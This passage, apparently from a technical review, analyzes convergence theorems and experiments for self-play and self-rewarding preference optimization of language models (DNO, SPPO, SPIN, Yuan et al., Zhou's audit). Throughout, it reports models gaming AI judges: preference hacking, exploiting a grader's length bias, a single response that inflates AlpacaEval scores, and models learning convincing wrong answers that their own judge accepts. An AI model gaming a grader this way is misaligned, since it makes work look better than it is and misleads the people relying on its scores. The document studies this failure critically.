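The scores also seem to depend on which other responses are in the query. The teacher wrote its responses in advance, yet their average score fell from 4.99 to 4.62 and then 4.59 over three rounds as the student model improved. Rosset and colleagues were unsure whether this was harmless or "symptomatic of a deeper problem". New prompts in each round could explain some of the fall, but the teacher's last-round average was 4.87 in a comparison run that trained only on pairs the teacher won. The two runs had the same number of prompts in every round, so both probably used the same teacher responses, scored alongside responses from different students. The theorem's oracle, by contrast, is a fixed function of the prompt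 and two responses.

The simplified algorithm also changes the loss. The exact version trains the policy toward a target of σ(r_t(x,y) − r_t(x,y′)) for each pair. If one response wins 80% of the time against the current policy and another wins 30%, the target is σ(0.5), or 62%. The target can't exceed σ(1), or 73%, because win rates lie between 0 and 1. The simplified version uses the DPO loss, which in effect sets the target to 100%. It applies this loss only to pairs in which the winner scores 5 or 6 and the loser scores at least 2 points lower, or 1 point lower if the student wrote the winner.

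To justify this, Rosset and colleagues note that multiplying both the win rates and η by the same constant pushes the targets toward 100% without changing the exact update. For the pair above, a constant of about 9 gives a target of 99%. However, their experiments mostly used a coefficient of 0.1 or 0.05 in the DPO loss. A coefficient of 0.1 implies an original η of about 0.011, so the exact update would multiply the odds of the better response by e^46, an almost total switch to that response rather than a cautious step. Training presumably stopped far short of this, since the model made at most one pass over each round's new pairs.

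Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, reimplemented the practical algorithm and concluded that it "does not inherit these guarantees", in part because it uses finite samples, relies on AI ratings and filters the pairs. They also note that a large gap on a rating scale need not mean a large gap in win rate.

### What the benchmark results show

The largest DNO experiment trained Orca-2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, for six rounds, each on about 100,000 prompts. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-Turbo graded the model's responses to 805 prompts against its own.

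Rosset and colleagues report that the win rate rose from 7% to 33%, "even after controlling for response length", but the 7% is a raw win rate and the 33% is a length-controlled one, which adjusts statistically for the grader's tendency to favor long responses. The raw win rate rose from 7.0% to 34.4%, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 33.1%. The gain after controlling for length is therefore still large, but it is 22 points rather than 26.

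The scores didn't rise in every round. The length-controlled win rate fell to 9.0% after the first round, and the raw win rate fell from 35.0% to 34.4% in the last. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that an AI model also grades, the average score rose from 6.88 to a peak of 7.42 after two rounds and ended at 6.97. These results don't contradict the theorem, which compares each policy with the previous one using one fixed judge and prompts from the training distribution, but the inequality alone can't explain the benchmark results.

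The paper doesn't measure how often GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts are correct. Rosset and colleagues cite correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and the ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses. Those figures suggest that the grader can usually rank different models correctly, but they don't show how accurate it is on the responses of a model trained on the grader's verdicts.

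GPT-4-Turbo supplied the teacher's responses, the training scores, the opponent's responses and the final grades. A rising win rate is therefore evidence that the optimization worked and carried over to new prompts and a different grading format, but it doesn't show whether the answers got better or only suited GPT-4-Turbo more. In the three-answer example, a grader with the judge's blind spot would give win rates over the starting policy of 62%, 72% and 81% after the first, second and third rounds.

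Tests with known answers avoid this problem, and their results were mixed. In a smaller three-round run, accuracy on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K fell from 63.5% to 54.2%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, rose from 48.9% to 60.6%, and the average over six tests rose from 65.2% to 67.5%. Rosset and colleagues caution that they didn't train the model to give the bare answers these tests use. Response length is another warning sign. The model's average response went from 162 words to 671 after one round, then fell to 361 after two. Rosset and colleagues describe the spike as "wasted computation optimizing towards a spurious signal".

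### Changing the grader or the judge

Munos and colleagues did more to check their judge. Their preference model, trained on about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries, agreed with human ratings on about 78% of held-out pairs. They then graded the trained policies with PaLM 2 Large, a different and much larger model.

A policy trained through self-play beat a standard RLHF policy 74% of the time when the training judge scored the comparisons, but 49% of the time when PaLM 2 did. The 74% figure includes an adjustment for how far each policy had moved from the starting model, which may explain part of the gap. Under PaLM 2's scoring, a policy trained only to beat the starting model did so 94% of the time but won only 15% of its comparisons with the RLHF policy. Munos and colleagues suggest that this policy may have been "preference hacking", or overfitting to the judge. PaLM 2 is only a stand-in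 for human judges, and it could share some of the training judge's errors.

Tsai and colleagues kept the grader fixed and changed the training judge. In their main runs, GPT-4o filled all four roles, and three rounds of DNO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 31.7% to 45.3%. When Llama 3.1 70B scored the training responses instead, with GPT-4o still grading the results, the gain shrank from 13.6 points to 8.4. GPT-4o may be the more accurate judge, or it may favor models that have learned its preferences. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and they ran each configuration only once.

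Other research suggests that a shared judge can inflate scores considerably. Tsai and colleagues cite Li and colleagues, who measured how much AI judges favor models trained on data from a related model. The average bias was about 24% when the judge had generated the data itself and 3% to 9% when the judge and the model that generated the data came from the same family. These figures come from other settings, so they can't be used to correct the DNO results. Tsai and colleagues also cite Zheng and colleagues, who showed that a single response, written to exploit the grader and returned for every prompt, achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

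DNO showed no sign of producing anything so extreme, but the length problem recurred. The average response from a second model, Mistral 7B, grew from 1,375 characters to 7,506 over three rounds. Tsai and colleagues didn't collect human preferences. They say the most important missing tests include using a judge from outside the GPT family and comparing responses of matched length.

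## Self-Play Preference Optimization: convergence to what the judge prefers

In the main DNO experiments, the same model supplied both the training verdicts and the final grades. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) separated the two roles in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. Their method, SPPO, trains on verdicts from PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. They graded the trained models with GPT-4-Turbo, tests that have known answers, and PairRM itself, so readers can see where PairRM's grades differed from the other results.

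Their theorem covers a question that DNO's improvement inequality leaves open, namely where repeated updates end up.

### The theorem about the average policy

SPPO's exact update is the same as DNO's, except that η multiplies the win rate instead of dividing it, so a larger η means a larger step. Wu and colleagues proved that if the model can represent every update exactly and η is proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, the mixture of all T policies has a duality gap that shrinks like 1/√T.

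The proof uses a 1999 result by Freund and Schapire, which limits how much a player who updates this way can lose compared with any fixed policy. Wu and colleagues let the player's opponent in each round be its own current policy, against which it wins exactly half the time. Rearranging gives a guarantee against every rival policy π:

P(mixture ≻ π) ≥ (1 − e^(−η)) / (2η) − KL(π ‖ π_1) / (ηT)

For small η, the first term is about 1/2 − η/4, so small steps keep it close to one half, but they make the second term larger unless there are many rounds. The best choice of η guarantees a win rate of at least 1/2 − √(K/T), where K is the rival's KL divergence from the starting policy.

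If the starting policy chooses evenly among three responses, K is at most 1.1, and about 440 rounds guarantee a win rate of 45% against any rival. Language models need far more rounds. If a rival always gives one particular 100-word response, and the starting model assigns each word of that response a probability of one third, K is about 110 and the same guarantee takes about 44,000 rounds.

The theorem assumes no more about the judge than DNO's inequality does, and Wu and colleagues state the underlying result "for any oracle". The mixture therefore approaches the equilibrium for whichever judge is used. In the three-answer example, that equilibrium is to always give the persuasive wrong answer.

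### From the theorem to three rounds of training

Wu and colleagues ran three rounds with η = 1,000. With these values, the first term of the guarantee is 0.0005, so the guaranteed win rate is at most 0.05%. An exact update with this η would multiply a response's odds by about 22,000 for each percentage point of win-rate advantage. The real updates were presumably much smaller, since each round made one pass over about 20,000 prompts.

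They also used the last policy instead of the mixture. The last policy can move away from the equilibrium while the mixture approaches it. Take a game whose equilibrium π* gives every response some probability, such as the circular preferences of Munos and colleagues' three groups. Each exact update changes the policy's distance from equilibrium by

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = log Z − η/2

Z is the average of exp(η × win rate) over the current policy's responses, and their average win rate is one half. Because the exponential function is convex, log Z is at least η/2. The distance therefore never shrinks, and it grows whenever the win rates differ. With η = 1,000 and a starting policy that gives responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 50%, 25% and 25%, exact updates would lead the policy to give response 2 almost every time after the first round, response 3 after the second and third,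 and response 1 after the fourth. If the judge prefers one response to all the others, the last policy also converges to that response when the steps are small enough.

The theorem also assumes exact win rates, but Wu and colleagues estimated them from five sampled responses per prompt. For each response, they averaged PairRM's probabilities that it beats each of the five, counting its comparison with itself as one half. A response that always beats the other four therefore gets an estimate of 0.9. They trained only on the responses with the highest and lowest PairRM scores.

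Using only those two responses for the estimate made little difference. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 28.3% with two samples and 28.5% with five. SPPO therefore seems to tolerate random error in the estimates. Both versions used PairRM, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of systematic error.

The loss also contains an assumption about the judge. Computing log Z takes a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues replaced it with η/2, the correct value if every pairwise preference is a coin toss. For a judge with a strict ranking of all responses, they calculate a value close to η. They chose η/2 partly because human preferences can be circular, and they argue that the constant doesn't need to be exact.

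### PairRM and the other graders

Wu and colleagues cite benchmarks as evidence of PairRM's quality. On these, it beats most reward models built from language models and performs about as well as one with 13 billion parameters. But the benchmarks use other models' responses, so they don't cover the induced distribution. The team also chose the hyperparameters that gave the highest PairRM win rate on held-out prompts.

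They applied the same procedure to DPO and to Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between winner and loser instead of an ever-larger one. All three methods started from Mistral 7B. The table shows each method's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-Turbo, as graded by GPT-4-Turbo, its average response length, and its accuracy on the GSM8K math test.

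| Model | Win rate | Length (characters) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.1% | 1,676 | 41.9% |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.8% | 1,723 | 40.3% |
| DPO, round 2 | 24.2% | 2,028 | 40.0% |
| DPO, round 3 | 22.3% | 2,189 | 32.3% |
| IPO, round 1 | 23.8% | 1,693 | 43.8% |
| IPO, round 2 | 21.1% | 2,660 | 39.2% |
| IPO, round 3 | 20.1% | 2,760 | 37.5% |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.8% | 1,855 | 43.8% |
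| SPPO, round 2 | 26.9% | 2,019 | 44.4% |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.5% | 2,163 | 42.7% |

PairRM rated each round of every method above the one before. It also ranked the third-round IPO model above the third-round SPPO model, and both above DPO. GPT-4-Turbo ranked SPPO first and IPO last, and its grades for IPO fell while PairRM's rose. DPO also lost 8 points on GSM8K between its first and third rounds. Since GSM8K problems have correct answers, that loss shows that more than a difference in taste was involved.

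Wu and colleagues attribute IPO's success with PairRM to a bias toward long responses, which IPO learned to exploit. IPO's responses grew from 1,693 to 2,760 characters, which fits this explanation, but length can't explain all the differences between models. The third-round DPO and SPPO models write responses of almost the same length, yet DPO is 6 points behind on win rate and 10 on GSM8K. Snorkel, an earlier model trained from the same starting point by three rounds of DPO with PairRM as the judge, writes responses about as long as IPO's, averaging 2,736 characters, but its win rate is 26.4%, compared with IPO's 20.1%.

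PairRM may also misjudge other kinds of responses, which the models trained with DPO and IPO produced and the SPPO model didn't. The loss functions may also have caused some of the damage. Wu and colleagues point out that DPO's loss only widens the gap between the winning and losing responses, which it can do without making the winning response more likely.

*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for the second explanation. It tested both methods with a different judge, a preference model with 8 billion parameters. The starting model, a newer version of Mistral 7B, scored 49.5% on GSM8K. Repeated DPO again lowered accuracy, to 45.7%, while SPPO ended at 49.9%. DPO's loss was smaller than with PairRM, but the prompts and starting model had also changed.

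### Did SPPO over-optimize?

SPPO's results are better than those of its rivals, and they hold for a second starting model, Llama 3 8B. Over three rounds, that model rose from 22.9% to 38.8% on the length-controlled measure, and its average over six tests with known answers rose from 68.4% to 70.3%. The Mistral results are more mixed. The average over the same six tests rose from 65.7% to 66.8% in two rounds, then slipped to 66.4%. On MT-Bench, the first two rounds scored below the starting model and the third scored slightly above it. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain this pattern.

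The SPPO paper uses a reranking test to argue that training did not over-optimize against PairRM. The trained model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo grades the one PairRM ranks highest. If training had already captured everything useful in PairRM's judgments, further selection by PairRM should not help. Reranking raised the third-round SPPO model's win rate from 28.5% to 32.1%.

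This is good evidence that PairRM could still tell better responses from worse ones among those the final model typically writes. But the selection is mild, since choosing the best of 16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely. The paper also doesn't give reranking results for the third-round DPO and IPO models, which did decline, so we don't know whether the test would have detected their problem. The benefit of reranking also shrank, from 5.3 points for the starting model to 3.6 for the final one.

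Wu and colleagues stopped after three rounds, so their results can't show what further training would do. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with SPPO, warns that repeated rounds can move the policy far from the starting model. It argues that PairRM may be inaccurate on the unfamiliar responses that result, which can cause over-optimization.

Tang and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the length-controlled win rate of Mistral 7B rose from 28.5% to 35.4%. The penalty keeps the policy away from PairRM's equilibrium, so the gain suggests that GPT-4-Turbo would not have rated outputs from that equilibrium highly. The penalty may also have made training more stable, and these results don't separate the two effects.

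### Getting the last policy to converge

Later theorems have mostly improved the convergence. Zhang and colleagues use optimistic mirror descent, in which each update uses the previous round's win rates to predict the next round's. Their bound on the duality gap shrinks like 1/T instead of 1/√T. For the rival with a KL divergence of 110, a gap of 0.1 would take about 420 rounds instead of 44,000.

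That guarantee still applies to the average policy, but the algorithm returns the last one. Zhang and colleagues concede that the last policy may not converge in their version of the game. Their theorem uses a step size of at most 1/2, but their experiments used about 67 to 200. The proof treats the win rates as exact, so it has no term for noise or bias. With a biased judge, the average policy would approach that judge's equilibrium at the same rate.

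*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) says existing algorithms guarantee either that the average policy converges or, with a penalty added to each update, that the last policy does. The method in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. Its last policy converges without such a penalty, at a linear rate after an initial phase, provided that some equilibrium gives every possible response a positive probability. That condition is hard to meet with language, because a single string of gibberish that loses to every other response violates it.

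Most of the other last-policy guarantees change the game. Each player's payoff loses β times its KL divergence from the starting model, which gives the game a unique equilibrium and pulls the policies toward it. With only two responses, this equilibrium has a simple formula:

odds of response 1 = starting odds × exp( (p − 1/2)/β )

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers response 1. Suppose response 1 is correct, an accurate judge would prefer it 55% of the time, and the starting odds are even. With β = 0.1, the equilibrium policy gives the correct response 62% of the time. This equilibrium rate stays at 62% if the judge's reported probabilities vary randomly around 55%, but falls to 38% if the judge consistently reports 45%.

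A smaller β makes the bias more damaging. With β = 0.01, the two targets are 99.3% and 0.7%, so the same 10-point error in the judge's probability determines almost every response.

### What the later theorems assume about error

The EGPO theorem of Zhou and colleagues covers the random case. EGPO takes a trial step, estimates win rates against the resulting trial policy, and uses them to take the real step from the original position. The errors in these win rates must average zero, be independent across responses, and be sub-Gaussian, which means that large errors are at least as rare as under a bell curve. With N possible responses and noise of size σ, the expected divergence from equilibrium after T updates is at most

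(1 − ηβ)^T × initial divergence + 4σ² · log(3N)/β

For three responses, β = 0.1 and σ = 0.05, the second term is 0.22, and halving σ cuts it to 0.055, so better estimates bring the policy closer to the target. But a judge with a consistent bias violates the zero-average condition, and reducing σ then only brings the policy closer to the wrong target, as in the two-response example.

The rate also depends heavily on N, because the theorem limits η to 1/(β + 2N + 1). With β = 0.1, the first term can shrink by 1.4% per update for three responses, but by only 0.000005% for a million.

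Zhou and colleagues define the preference in their theory as the ground truth, available by asking human annotators. In their language-model experiment, they used a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters in place of the annotators. They used its verdicts both for training and to calculate the final win rates, including EGPO's 77% against the starting model, so the experiment tests the optimization but not the judge's accuracy.

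A table with a separate entry for each response is also unrealistic for a language model. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) extended last-policy guarantees to some policies with shared parameters. Its proximal-point method solves a series of easier games, each with an extra penalty for moving away from the previous solution. In a simulated game, the distance from equilibrium did not fall steadily for any of the methods it was compared with, including EGPO.

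Their theorem allows some bias in the estimated gradient, the direction in which the algorithm adjusts the model, provided the bias stays below a fixed bound. It also requires sub-Gaussian noise and batches that grow during training. The bias arises partly because the algorithm cuts off extreme values, and it adds to the final error without moving the target. The judge's verdicts must still be random draws with the correct probabilities, so a biased judge would move the target here too.

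Tiapkin and colleagues used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model as the judge in training and a 27-billion-parameter one to grade the results. The larger model preferred their method to online DPO 53% of the time and to online IPO 56% of the time. The two judges may still share some biases because both are Gemma models.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) gives bias a larger role. It studies risk-sensitive games, in which a player cares about its bad outcomes as well as its average win rate. Estimates of such risk-sensitive quantities from a finite number of samples are usually biased, so the paper's theorem assumes only that the bias and variance stay below fixed bounds. The squared distance from equilibrium then has a part that shrinks with more rounds, a part due to variance that shrinks with smaller steps, and a part due to bias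 that neither more rounds nor smaller steps can remove.

Horwitz and colleagues remove most of this last part by estimating the bias during training and subtracting it. In a simulation with 15 samples per update, this reduced the remaining error about 50-fold. This works because the bias comes from having few samples and can be estimated from those same samples. They take the preference model as given, and its judgments contain no comparable information about its mistakes.

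Their inequality could still be useful for a flawed judge. If the bias includes the judge's systematic error, the inequality limits how far the final policy can be from the equilibrium under correct preferences. In the game without risk sensitivity, the limit on the squared distance is proportional to the bias divided by β. However, this requires a bound on the bias that holds for every policy training might reach, and PairRM's published benchmarks don't provide one.

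In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) build the judge's possible error into the game. They criticize earlier methods for treating a learned preference model as the truth, and instead look for the policy with the best worst-case result over all preferences within a chosen distance ρ of the model's. If the correct preferences lie within that distance, the policy does at least as well under them as in the worst case. The algorithm solves an approximate version of this game, with a 1/√T guarantee for the average policy.

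The guarantee then depends on ρ, the allowed distance, which the user chooses. Ahmed and colleagues measure the distance by adding up KL divergences over all pairs of responses. A judge that prefers a response 45% of the time, when the correct figure is 55%, uses up 0.02 of the allowance on that pair. A judge that prefers a persuasive wrong answer 99% of the time, when the correct figure is 1%, uses up 4.5, more than 200 times as much. Ahmed and colleagues suggest setting ρ from the number of comparisons in the data, which accounts for sampling error. That calculation would not account for a mistake that the annotators share, and collecting more of their comparisons would shrink ρ without reducing the mistake.

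## Self-rewarding models: convergence when the model is its own judge

The methods covered so far use a judge that is separate from the policy. Others have no separate judge and either compare the policy's responses with a fixed set of examples or have the policy grade them itself.

### SPIN: the training data as judge

Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) needs no preference labels. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) started with a model already trained to imitate a set of example responses. In each round, the current model writes a response to every prompt. A loss like DPO's, with the current model as the reference policy, then treats the example as the winner and the model's response as the loser, whether or not the example is better.

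If the network can represent the exact solution, each round gives

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · [ p_data(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ]^(1/λ)

where p_data is the distribution of the example responses and λ plays the role of β in DPO. The policy stops changing once it matches p_data. Chen and colleagues proved that the data distribution is a fixed point for a wide class of loss functions, and that for any other policy there is some λ at which training would still change it.

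Suppose the examples give the correct answer 80% of the time and the model gives it 50% of the time. With λ = 2, the model's share of correct answers rises to 67%, 74% and then 77% over three updates. If 60% of the examples contained a polished wrong answer, the model would converge on giving that answer 60% of the time under the same update. The examples therefore take the place of the judge, because the target in the theorem is their distribution, whatever its quality.

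The existence of a fixed point also doesn't guarantee that training converges to it. Each exact update multiplies the policy's distance from the data, measured in log-odds, by 1 − 1/λ, so the distance shrinks only if λ is above 1/2. With λ = 0.25, the model in this example would jump from 50% correct to 99.6% and then to almost 0%. Chen and colleagues note that a larger λ makes training more stable, but their theorems don't include this threshold.

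SPIN has the same optimum as ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same examples, so any advantage must come from getting closer to it. SPIN did get closer in the experiments, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six tests with known answers from 58.1 to 63.2, while more epochs of ordinary fine-tuning added less than one point. SPIN's gains shrank from 2.7 points in the first round to 1.3 in the second and approached zero by the fourth.

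Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human responses limits the model's performance. Their experiments used examples from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, so the limit there was set by those models rather than by humans.

### Models that grade their own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid a fixed ceiling by letting the judge improve along with the policy. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of grading. For each new prompt, the model then wrote four responses and scored each one three times, out of 5, for qualities such as relevance, usefulness and clarity. They used DPO to train it to prefer the response with the highest average score to the one with the lowest. The improved model wrote and graded the responses for the next round. Of the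 three successive models this produced, only the last two had learned from self-assigned scores.

The paper has no convergence theorem, but it does measure how often the judge agrees with people. On pairs of responses that people had ranked, the three models matched the human order 78.7%, 80.4% and 81.7% of the time. This is good evidence that two rounds of self-training did not harm the model's general ability to judge.

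However, people wrote the responses in this test, so it doesn't cover the induced distribution, which here is the model's own responses. Training also depends most on the judge's top scores, since they determine the winners, and the evidence for those scores is weaker. Among responses that the model gave a perfect 5, the share that people also ranked highest rose from 41.5% to 44.3%, then fell to 43.2%.

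With GPT-4 as the grader, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose across the three models, from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The researchers also compared responses to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they too favored the later models. But the average response more than doubled in length between the first model and the third, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes existing self-rewarding methods as performing poorly in mathematics.

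Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually. They left open whether their method is prone to reward hacking (over-optimization). *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found reward hacking in a related setup, where a model learned from its own answers to questions about its solutions. In long runs the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve. Putting the true answer in the evaluator's instructions for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

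### A theorem about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, set out to explain why models like Yuan and colleagues' improve. Their theorems use a different reward, though. Instead of a written score, a response's reward is its log-probability under the current model:

r_t(x,y) = log π_t(y|x)

A response therefore gets a high reward if the model is likely to write it. Fu and colleagues treat this as a proxy for the model's own assessment of quality. Substituting it into the usual KL-penalized objective gives the exact update

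π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities of the model's answers and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the model gives the wrong one 60% of the time.

| Round | Wrong answer | Correct answer | 1 / probability of top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.20 |
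| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

The last column, averaged over prompts, is what Fu and colleagues call the policy condition number:

κ_t = average over prompts of 1 / π_t(y*_t(x)|x)

Here y*_t(x) is the response that the round-t model is most likely to give. The condition number is 1 for a model that always gives the same response to a given prompt, and M for a model that chooses evenly among M responses. It can be very large for long responses. If a model's most likely response has 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and none of them has a probability above 0.9, that prompt contributes at least 37,000.

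In the theorems, a prompt counts as a failure when the trained model gives its own top response too little probability, whether or not that response is correct. By this measure, the model in the table is improving steadily.

**One round.** Fu and colleagues give a lower bound for a single round of training on n samples. They state that there are hard problems on which, for any algorithm, the share of prompts where the new model gives its own top response a probability of at most one half is at least on the order of

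√( κ_0 · log|Π| / n )

Here |Π| is the number of policies the algorithm can choose from. When κ_0 is as large as the number of samples, the bound implies that one round can't reliably make the model confident.

Taken literally, the bound can't hold for every algorithm, because an algorithm could ignore its data and return a model that answers "yes" to every prompt. This model gives its own top response a probability of 1, so it never fails. Fu and colleagues build on earlier work by Huang and colleagues, which has a similar bound without this problem because it requires the trained model to give the *starting* model's top response.

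**Many rounds.** The main theorem covers T rounds with n samples each. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

The second term in the brackets, which contains the starting model's condition number, shrinks exponentially as T grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model. They call this "a theoretical safeguard against model collapse", in which a flawed model might amplify its own biases.

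That conclusion depends on two constants, both minimums over all prompts and rounds. The confidence constant c is the lowest probability that the model gives its top response, and the margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. Nobody can know either constant before training ends, and both depend on the starting model because they include round 0.

c can't exceed the starting model's confidence on any prompt, so κ_0 is at most 1/c. The term that shrinks with each round is therefore never larger than the constant term, and extra rounds can at most halve the expression in brackets, whatever the starting model. For example, if c = 0.01, κ_0 = 25 and n = 10,000, the expression is 15 after one round, 11.5 after two and 10.5 after three, and it never falls below 10.

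Fu and colleagues also give a formula for how many rounds make the starting model's influence negligible:

T ≳ log(c·κ_0) / log(1 + √(nc))

Since c·κ_0 is at most 1, the formula always gives zero or a negative number. The definition of c also guarantees that the condition number stays at or below 1/c in every round, so the proof already assumes much of the stability it is meant to establish.

The theorem also requires β to be at most about 1/√n. For 10,000 samples that limit is about 0.01, and at that value the exact update would raise each probability to roughly the 101st power. The wrong answer in the table would go from 60% to almost exactly 100% in the first round, so later rounds would change almost nothing.

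The mathematics is still useful as a description of growing confidence. Fu and colleagues themselves write that the early rounds aren't meant to fit an external preference. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a model won't amplify its biases, since the table shows the exact update amplifying them.

### When sharpening helps

Raising probabilities to a power never changes which response is most likely, so repeated exact updates lead to a model that always gives the starting model's most likely response. Its accuracy is the share of prompts on which that response is correct. Training improves accuracy if this share is higher than the starting model's accuracy.

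For example, suppose every prompt has two possible answers, and the model is correct 60% of the time on some prompts and 40% on the rest. If 70% of prompts are the easier kind, accuracy starts at 54% and rises to 70%. If only 30% are, it starts at 46% and falls to 30%. The condition number is the same in both cases throughout training, so researchers can't use it to tell which case they are in.

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "sharpening" for training that shifts a model toward its highest-confidence responses. They point out that self-training can't create information that isn't already in the model. It can still be useful because finding a model's most likely response is computationally hard, while calculating the probability of a given response is easy. A model might therefore assign a good answer a higher probability than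 any other single response and still rarely produce it.

In their theorems, they also measure success by the probability of the top response, and they acknowledge a "tacit assumption" that the most likely response is a useful one. The number of samples needed grows with a coverage coefficient, the same quantity as Fu and colleagues' κ_0. One of their two training methods also needs a margin between the top response and other responses, but only in the starting model.

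Huang and colleagues also tested the assumption and found that confidence was a usable guide to correctness for the models and tasks they studied. They drew 50 responses per prompt from each of seven models on six tasks and kept the response with the highest probability. This often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. On the MATH dataset, Phi-3.5-Mini's correct responses had noticeably higher probabilities than its incorrect ones.

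In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it for the average log-probability it assigned to its own tokens. On 22 problems, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already favored, whether right or wrong. On the other three, its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

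They also trained the model on about 17,000 problems, rewarding answers that matched the most common answer among its own attempts. At first this worked as well as training with the true answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Tuning the settings delayed the collapse until about 1,000 steps but didn't prevent it. He et al. proved that this kind of training converges to a policy that always gives the most common answer, provided that answer stays the same throughout training.

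Rewarding the probability of the whole response led the model to write very short answers, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Fu and colleagues' reward is the logarithm of that probability, so it ranks responses in the same order. Rewarding the average over tokens instead led the model to pad its answers with repetitive text.

Errors on the training problems don't always predict errors elsewhere. He et al. trained the model separately on each of six problems for which its highest-reward answers were mostly wrong, and it still learned to solve two other problems correctly. They argue that training made the model more confident in general, and that its confidence happened to favor the correct answers to those two problems.

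He et al. do not analyze general self-rewarding methods such as that of Yuan et al. A model's written verdict on an answer can differ from the probability it assigns to that answer, so evidence about rewards based on one isn't conclusive for rewards based on the other.

### An audit with hidden answers

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested written verdicts directly. The main experiments used Qwen3 models on GSM8K. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, then judged each answer without seeing the correct answer. DPO then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

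Zhou then compared the model's final answers to test questions with the true answers. Neither the model nor the judge had access to this check, and it was not used in training. A rise in the judge's pass rate without a matching rise in accuracy would therefore be a sign of over-optimization.

On the full test set of 1,319 questions, the 4-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while its accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. These figures are averages over three runs, with little variation between runs. The wrong answers that the judge accepted had become shorter on average and were cleanly laid out, but their arithmetic was still wrong.

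Judges not used in training also accepted more of the wrong answers. The table shows their false-positive rates before and after training for the first of the three runs.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Zhou describes these errors as a shared blind spot. The rise for Llama was only 9 points, so some of what the model learned was specific to its own family. But all the judges accepted many wrong answers even before training, and requiring three of them to agree didn't fix this. Training against the three-judge panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%.

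Learning works in Rad and colleagues' model only if the judge's true-positive rate is higher than its false-positive rate. The difference between the two rates fell from 0.31 to 0.06.

To find out whether DPO itself had inflated the pass rate, Zhou repeated the training with an exact-match reward, which checks each answer against the true one. The gap between pass rate and accuracy then changed by less than 0.01, so the judge's verdicts were responsible for the inflation. Accuracy, which had stayed flat under the judge, rose by only about 3 points even with perfect verdicts, so this short training run could never have improved it much.

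**The bound.** Zhou also analyzes how large the gap between pass rate and accuracy can get. If a is the model's accuracy,

pass rate − a = (1 − a) × false-positive rate − a × false-negative rate ≤ 1 − a

where the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. Zhou presents the bound as falsifiable, but it is close to a matter of arithmetic, since a pass rate can't exceed 1. An experiment could contradict it only in the version that uses accuracy *before* training, and only if accuracy fell. The informative result is how near the gap came to its limit. In the main experiment it reached 0.735 out of a possible 0.791.

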